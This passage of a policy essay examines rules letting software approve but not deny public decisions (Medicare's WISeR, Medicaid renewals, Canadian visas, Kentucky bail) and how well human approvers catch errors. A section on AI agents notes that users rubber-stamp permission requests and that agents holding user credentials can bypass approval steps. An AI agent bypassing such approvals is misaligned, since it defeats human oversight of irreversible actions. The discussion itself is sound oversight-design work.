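Waiting times depend on what the agency does with the hours it saves. If it keeps all its staff, the queue moves faster. If it halves its staff, the remaining officials have 250 hours for 291 hours of work, and the backlog grows by about 55 people a month.

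### Five programmes

| Programme | Decided without a person's judgement | Reserved for a person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California health insurance, SB 1120 | Approving treatment | Refusing, delaying or reducing treatment as medically unnecessary | 5 working days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Medicare's WISeR | Approving a request for cover | Refusing it | 72 hours |
| Canadian visitor visas | Approving eligibility in routine cases | Deciding admissibility, and every refusal | No legal deadline |
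| Medicaid renewal | Renewing cover | Nothing in particular if the person returns no form | Usually at least 30 days to return the form |
| Kentucky pretrial release | Releasing low-risk defendants accused of minor offences | Setting bail for everyone else | 24 hours |

Kentucky's rule is automatic, although court staff apply it. They check each defendant against fixed criteria and release those who meet them without calling a judge.

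### Clinicians who must sign the refusal

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, forbids state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may do so, after considering the patient's own records and the treating doctor's recommendation. Without the ban on delay, an insurer could comply by leaving difficult requests unanswered.

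Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws with different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers from basing a refusal solely on AI, whereas Texas forbids an automated system from making even part of that decision. A clinician who quickly agrees with a recommendation to refuse may therefore satisfy Nebraska's rule but not Texas's.

No published evaluation seems to have measured whether these laws reduce wrongful refusals. California lets patients ask independent doctors to review a refusal and publishes the results, so researchers could compare refusals before and after 2025, though the comparison would leave out patients who never asked for a review.

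WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a trial of approval before treatment in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. According to Representative DelBene's office (2026), the trial runs in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031 and covers services such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says a qualified clinician must review every refusal.

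CMS pays the companies a share of the savings. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that CMS believes this rewards the companies for getting decisions right the first time, and that CMS can cut their pay or remove them if it finds problems with their refusals. But EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. If a company earned $300 for refusing a $3,000 procedure, a poor score would still leave it at least $270.

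The companies earn nothing from refusals that patients or doctors successfully appeal. This is a better safeguard, but its effect depends on how many people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, about one refusal in nine is appealed. At that rate, the companies would keep their payment for nearly 90% of refusals, whether or not those refusals were right.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS started the programme because it considers some of these services wasteful or open to fraud, so a high refusal rate could partly mean that the programme is working.

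The evidence of delay is clearer. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers in April 2026. Before WISeR, they had waited one day for urgent requests and three days for others. Nearly 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections to treat pain. EFF found one request that went unanswered for 83 days. CMS's rule protects patients from refusals that no clinician has read, but leaving a patient in pain without an answer for weeks is in effect a refusal.

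Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This was probably the least harmful way to fail, because it left patients roughly where they had been before the trial.

The programme is still fairly small. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the services the programme covers. EFF reports that planners considered adding urgent services such as air ambulances and cancer treatment, according to a 2025 planning document. A two-week delay could do far more damage for those services. WISeR may be repealed before any such expansion, following a determination by the Government Accountability Office, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO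 Determination*.

### A form in place of a person

Medicaid has a rule that lets data checks approve but not deny coverage, and it applies only to the first step of a renewal. States must first try to confirm from wage records and other data that a person still qualifies. If the data confirm it, the state renews the coverage without the person having to do anything. If they don't, the state cannot end the coverage for that reason alone and must send the person a form.

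But if the form doesn't come back, the state can close the case without anyone considering whether the person qualifies. Neither the software nor an official has refused the person. Indiana cut off Omega Young in a similar way after she missed an appointment.

In 2023, states resumed checking whether everyone on Medicaid was still eligible, after a pause during the pandemic. More than 25 million people lost coverage, roughly seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as a missing form. Some of them had moved to other insurance and had no reason to reply, so not all of these losses were mistakes. Meanwhile, automatic checks renewed millions of people who might otherwise have lost coverage over paperwork.

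The federal government also found that about 30 states had been running the check on whole households. If the software could confirm eligibility for a child but not for the parent, who faces a lower income limit, the state sent the family a form. If the family didn't return it, the state removed the child as well, although its own data showed the child was eligible. After the government intervened, nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, kept or regained their coverage.

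A state could close this gap by having an official check the records and try to phone people who don't reply before ending their coverage. This would cost more than sending a second letter, but the official would have to review only the cases where the data didn't settle eligibility and the person didn't return the form.

### When an approval does harm

The case for a one-way rule assumes that wrong approvals do little harm. Kentucky's programme is a good test of this because a person it releases could hurt somebody. Between 2013 and 2017, the state introduced automatic release for people arrested for non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours who scored below 8 on a risk scale from 2 to 12. About 21% of cases met the criteria. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compares these cases with others in the same counties, before and after the change.

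Judges had previously released only 20% of these low-risk defendants without financial conditions. They had required a third to pay bail, $360 on average, and many couldn't find the money quickly. After the change, eligible defendants spent about 42% less time in jail, or 20.7 hours less each.

For every 1,000 eligible defendants, this amounts to about 860 fewer days in jail, 33 more missed court dates and 7 more arrests for new offences. The last figure is uncertain, and the true effect could be anything from 3 fewer arrests to 17 more. Albright's estimate for new violent offences was smaller and also indistinguishable from zero.

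The risk was larger than average for defendants who would otherwise have had to pay bail. Albright estimated that release led to the rearrest of an extra 4.6% of them, though the statistical significance of this result depends on the method. For each additional rearrest, about ten people avoided a longer stay in jail. That seems a good tradeoff for people accused of shoplifting or driving without a license, because even a few days in jail can do a lot of damage. It would not be worth the risk for people accused of stabbing someone, and under Kentucky's criteria a judge decides their cases.

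Kentucky still uses the rule, in a revised form since January 2024. Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant (2024) report in *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* that the rule ended custody in about 18% of district court cases over two years.

Wrongly approving a licence can be more dangerous. When someone buys a gun from an American dealer, the FBI approves the sale at once if its databases show no possible match, and an examiner reviews any possible match. If the examiner hasn't finished after three working days, federal law generally lets the dealer go ahead. In April 2015 Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way, because the examiner hadn't found the record of a drug arrest that should have stopped the sale. Two months later he killed nine people at a church in Charleston. An official who finds such a record after the sale can ask agents to retrieve the gun, but the buyer may already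 have used it.

A wrong approval can also hurt the person who receives it. Trials have found that arthroscopy helps an arthritic knee no more than a sham operation does, so approving it exposes the patient to surgery without benefit. A family that receives an allowance by mistake may have to repay it after spending it. An agency that lets software approve payments should therefore decide in advance not to reclaim money from people who answered its questions honestly. The Social Security Administration, for example, usually does not reclaim the provisional payments it makes to disabled applicants.

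When the number of places is fixed, each wrong approval takes a place from someone who qualifies. *AllotNet* cites a payment programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, 53% of the households the software selected were not in that group, and it missed 53% of those that were. A rule that lets software approve but never deny does little to protect the missed households once the money has run out.

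### The people left in the queue

Canada began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and in January 2022 it extended this to all visitor visa applications from abroad. The software identifies routine applications, such as some from people Canada has approved in the past ten years, and approves their eligibility, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). It sorts the rest by complexity and sends them to officers.

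An officer still checks each applicant's admissibility, including criminal records and security. This division is sensible because a mistake about someone's travel plans is much less serious than admitting a violent criminal. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* adds that no AI tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

Applicants who fail the automatic check may still be worse off for it. People with earlier approvals are more likely to pass, so someone an officer wrongly refused five years ago loses that advantage and joins the slower queue. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, by an immigration lawyer, describes the groups sent to officers as medium and high risk. An officer who knows how the system works could treat a file's presence in the slower queue as a warning, even if the system doesn't recommend refusal.

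Officers could become more suspicious even without seeing a label. In the worked example, they used to see 200 people who didn't qualify among 1,000 applicants, or one in five. Once the software has approved the clear cases, they see 188 among 388, nearly one in two. They can reasonably expect a higher share of bad applications, but the applicants who qualify have done nothing to deserve the extra doubt.

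Canadian courts have offered little help in detecting this. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man denied a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, using material that software had assembled. It held that the question was whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. This is a fair test of the officer's reasons, but an officer who was harsher because of the queue would probably not write that down, so the court would have no evidence of it to examine.

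Applicants seldom have the evidence to raise the point. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who are refused or wait for months often can't tell whether the software sorted their file. A court cannot easily compare how two groups of applicants were treated if nobody knows who was in which group.

Audits have not settled the question either. The National Research Council of Canada reviewed the visa software in 2018, but IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* notes that the review does not cover everything in the directive that took effect the following year. In 2023 the Auditor General found that IRCC often finished newer applications for permanent residence while older ones stayed in its backlog. That audit shows that a department can leave its harder cases waiting while it reports quick answers for others, but it concerned a different kind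 of application and doesn't show that sorting software caused the delays.

The best evidence against the worry comes from Kentucky. Albright found no sign that judges there became harsher towards defendants who didn't qualify for automatic release, and the bail they set for these defendants stayed much the same. However, the judges receive a full file on each of these defendants, with the criminal history, risk scores and a recommendation, according to Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*. They also know that many defendants miss out on automatic release because of the charge, which is a poor guide to whether they will come to court. A visa officer may find it harder to know why a file failed the check.

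Kentucky's defendants also face a shorter wait in jail, because staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking. But if nobody can reach the judge, the defendant stays in jail until staff try again.

### Where the rule fits

Letting an algorithm approve but never deny suits decisions in which a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, counting everyone affected and not only the applicant. Renewing health cover fits well, because a mistaken renewal costs the state some money while a mistaken cut can leave a sick person without treatment. Releasing a shoplifter probably fits. Approving a gun purchase or a foster carer doesn't, because a wrongful approval can endanger a stranger or a child who has no say in the decision.

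The organisation must also be able to correct a wrong approval easily, which depends partly on how the system is designed. Canada's software approves only an applicant's eligibility, and an officer can still refuse the visa. A council could let software approve the first month of an allowance and have an official check the claim before the second, which would limit each mistake to one payment. Checking a random sample of the automatic approvals would show how often they are wrong. Complaints would not show this, because people rarely appeal when they get what they asked for.

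Officials should not treat a failed automatic check as a verdict. The agency can hide the software's sorting from them and tell them why files commonly fail, for example because a tax record is missing. It can also mix some of the clear cases into the queue unmarked. In the worked example, adding a tenth of the 612 clear cases would take about 30 hours but lower the share of bad applications only from 48% to 42%, still far above the share officials used to see. The mixed-in cases are more useful as a test. If officials refuse many of them, either the software approves too readily or the officials have become too strict, and someone can read the files to find out which.

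Missing a time limit should have a consequence. The agency can then pay provisionally where wrong approvals do little harm, and pass the case to a more senior official where they are dangerous, as with guns. Companies that earn money from refusals, like those in WISeR, have little reason to hurry, so they should lose more than a tenth of their fee for delay.

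## Making the approval step catch errors

Any rule that reserves a decision for a person, including a one-way rule, relies on that person to notice when the software is wrong. Requiring an official's signature does not protect a man from wrongful removal if the official would have signed whatever the file contained. How often officials notice errors depends partly on what they see first and how long they have to review the case.

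### Four forms of approval

An official can read the file and record a decision before seeing the software's, and someone can then review any case where the two differ. This saves no labour, but the software cannot sway the official's first judgement, and each disagreement points to a possible mistake by one or the other. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own answers first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Deciding first therefore helps most where officials are at least as accurate as the software.

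Reviewing a recommendation is quicker, and it can work well. The Colorado social workers who saw a risk score made better choices about which families to visit. But a wrong recommendation can lead a competent person to abandon the right answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

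Under a corroboration rule, the official may approve an action only after finding evidence for it that does not come from the software. California's bill on dismissals would require this. One independent fact is often enough, so this takes less time than deciding the case from scratch. The rule is suited to catching factual mistakes, such as a wrong permit date or a face match to a man who was at work at the time. The official should also have to look for evidence against the action, since someone who searches only for support will often find some.

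Two people can share the decision. If each independently stops half of the errors, together they stop three-quarters. If the second sees the first's signature and trusts it, the pair may catch few more errors than one person would, while taking twice the staff time. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in simulated flights that two-person crews were about as likely as people working alone to be misled by faulty automation. The second official should therefore record a view before seeing the first official's.

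An organisation should at least require corroboration before a removal or a similar loss. Having officials decide before they see the software's recommendation is worth the extra time if they have access to facts that the software lacks.

### A randomized trial with a judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested what a recommendation adds to a judge's own decision. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses an arrested person's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature alone or to require cash bail.

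*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The table is calculated from its counts.

| Software's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

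Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them from 69.9% to 75.5%. But the judge did not simply rubber-stamp them, and still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because when the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Random assignment still allows a comparison, because it makes the number of people who would have behaved well if released on a signature about the same in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 700 in each would have behaved well. If the judge releases 560 of those people on a signature in one group and 570 in the other, the second group had ten fewer needless bail orders. Calculating that difference doesn't require knowing the number 700.

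By this measure, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the estimates were fairly precise. The software was not reliably wrong in the cases where the judge overruled it. Still, following the software alone would have been worse, because it would have imposed more needless cash bail, especially on non-white people. Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge to the software even if a needless bail order is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime.

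So the human decision was worth having in Dane County, and the recommendation added little to it. These were interim data from one county, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, likewise concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond and how their responses vary. The judge in Dane County had to decide every case anyway, whereas an official clearing a list of proposed actions can approve each one with a click, which makes it easier to go along with them.

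### How often people simply accept

Green's doubts about human oversight, published in 2022, rested on earlier research. Later work supports many of them but suggests they apply less generally. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on the better one when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. An approver is therefore useful if they have relevant knowledge that the software lacks.

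Approvers trained in using AI can still miss its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, advice from a chatbot on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small, but it tested an approver's main task, noticing a plausible mistake.

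People can follow a system without trusting it completely. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations, or neutral ones, people picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. These were volunteers with nothing at stake, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might be more careful.

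Paid professionals can approve decisions just as quickly when their employer wants speed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software that flagged mismatched claims to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so these refusals were effectively automated.

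The important measure is whether the approver rejects the wrong recommendations. Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of this, because a person should accept nearly everything from software that is nearly always right. The judge in Dane County disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations, but seeing them did not make the judge more accurate.

### A tool that recommends people for enforcement

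The British Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which migrants its staff should consider for immigration action. The software applies rules written by the department to case records and lists the results in order of priority. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year obtaining documents about the tool, argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that the tool's design pushes officials to accept its suggestions. The group says that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

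The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a training guide for staff who supervise reporting migrants and offenders, largely supports the first claim. An official who accepts a recommendation presses "accept" and then "confirm". One who rejects it must tick at least one reason from a list. Written detail is optional, though "desirable", unless the official ticks "reason not listed". Putting a case on hold also requires a reason. Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work than accepting it, but the extra work is only a tick and sometimes a sentence, which is less than "an explanation" suggests.

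The Information Commissioner's Office, which decides disputes over access to official information, recorded the Home Office's account in its *Decision notice* (2024). The department says that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and checks a random sample of the data and rules every year. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because the official still has to enter it in the main casework system, so one careless click cannot remove anyone. This step may also make accepting a recommendation more work than clicking one of the two buttons.

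The two sides also disagree about which decisions the tool affects. Privacy International found references to deportations and bail conditions in the training material. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case to take up next and does not recommend bail conditions or removal directions. The regulator accepted this, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents and did not test how well officials catch mistakes.

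The guide rightly tells officials to read the notes in the casework system as well as the tool's own screens before they decide. But if the mistake is in those records, both will show it. Privacy International points to thousands of people whom Home Office records have listed with a wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The man whose valid permit a computer recorded as expired would look removable in both, and an official would find the error only by asking him or seeing a copy of the permit.

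A better screen would make officials explain an acceptance as fully as a rejection. It could require them to name the document that confirms the person's status and say when someone last contacted that person. If an action is hard to undo, accepting should take more effort than rejecting. The Home Office could also settle much of the argument by publishing how often officials reject recommendations and how often later checks find them right.

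### Agents that pause before irreversible steps

With AI agents, the question of when to ask for approval comes up many times an hour. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code for its user. The user first edits and accepts a plan, and the agent later pauses for approval of high-stakes actions. When booking a shuttle to work, for instance, it asks the user to enter the payment details and approve the booking. The designers aimed to interrupt people as little as possible, but they found no reliable signal of when an interruption is right, so they set the rule for clarifying questions by testing the system.

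Users who are constantly asked for approval get used to saying yes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is sensible for edits they can reverse, but a poor choice for a payment or a deleted database.

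Someone has to decide which steps are irreversible. If the agent decides, it will probably misclassify any action it misunderstands. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, but it used its own model to classify them. The agent's developer can mark deletion as dangerous in general, but only the customer knows whether a particular file has a backup.

Many programming agents run with their user's own credentials, which lets them bypass an approval step. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a written policy, rather than the agent, determines which actions need approval and who may give it. A separate program holds the password or key for those actions and uses it only if it finds a matching approval. Each approval covers one exact version of the work, so it lapses if the agent changes anything afterwards.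 Public offices could apply the same rule to removal orders, so that a signature expires when the file changes.

The design's developers tested it by replaying 271,035 records of past work, not by running it in a live organisation. In the translation records, a single rule that let some work skip review caused the extra disagreement with past human decisions. The policy can also leave out a dangerous action, but an organisation can reduce that risk by making any action the policy does not mention wait for approval.

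### Testing with known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its approvers catch by testing them with known errors. It should take decisions that appeals or audits have overturned, restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, and add it to the queue unmarked. Approvers should know that tests happen but not which files are tests, and the system must be unable to carry out a test decision. Airports do something similar when software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards.

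Errors inserted to test reviewers have to be about as rare as real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test in which every fifth file is wrong would therefore overstate how well officials catch errors if they normally see one in 200 files.

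Suppose an agency's software proposes 10,000 removals a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is 50 people. The agency decides in advance that more than ten wrongful removals a year would be indefensible, so its officials must stop at least 80% of the errors. It inserts 100 test files over the year, about 1% of the workload, and will suspend the software if officials stop fewer than 70 of them. A team that stops 80% of errors on average would fail this test by chance in fewer than one year in 100, while a team that stops only 60% would fail in about 97 years in 100.

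| Measure | What it can reveal | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors stopped | Whether the step works | Suspend the software below 70 in 100 |
| Time on each file | Whether the official could have opened the records | Re-check the work if most files take under 10 minutes |
| Proposals rejected, by official | Officials who agree with everything, or almost nothing | Re-check anyone below 0.4% |
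| Files per official per day | Whether there is time for a real check | 11, and the rest wait |

The caseload limit is based on half an hour for each careful check and five and a half hours of reading a day. If more proposals arrive, the agency should slow the software down or hire staff, because raising the limit would leave officials too little time to check each proposal carefully. The time records show whether officials use the full half hour.

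Low rejection rates can be a sign of missed errors before the agency inserts any tests. An official can't stop more wrong proposals than they reject in total. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong and an official rejects 0.1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. An official with a high rejection rate may be blocking sound proposals, so the agency should also have someone re-read a sample of rejections.

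The agency should not judge individual officials on a few tests, because one who stops five errors out of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. The results are more useful for improving the approval step. They might show, for instance, that officials never notice errors they could find only by telephoning the person affected.

Suspending the software needs as much planning as the test. Someone outside the team that runs it should have the power to order a suspension, and the office's workload must not affect the decision. For removals, suspension means that the software stops proposing people and officials choose and check cases themselves. Where waiting is dangerous, as with emergency aid, the agency needs provisional payments ready before it switches the software off. The agency should also repeat the test after any substantial change to the software,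 since officials may have learned to spot only the old version's mistakes.

### Is a weak approver worse than none?

A weak approver may do harm by hiding who is responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The agency can point to the official's signature, the official can say that the computer recommended the decision, and a court may see it as an ordinary human decision. Some people will trust the signature and not appeal. In Britain, claimants also lose their right to a human review if the signature counts as meaningful involvement.

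Even an approver who stops only one wrongful removal in ten spares someone a year abroad, and dismissing that approver would not make the agency more willing to accept blame. The agency can remove most of the harm by making a named senior manager answerable for the error rate, publishing the test results, and telling people that software proposed the decision. When the agency decides a person's rights of review, it should not count an approver who fails the tests as human involvement.

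If the tests show that human approval does not catch errors well and the agency cannot improve it, the response should depend on the harm. For a delayed refund, the agency can drop the approval step, say openly that software decides, and move the staff to audits and appeals. For a removal or a detention, dropping the step would leave the person with no safeguard until after the harm, so the agency should stop the software from proposing those actions until the approval step works.
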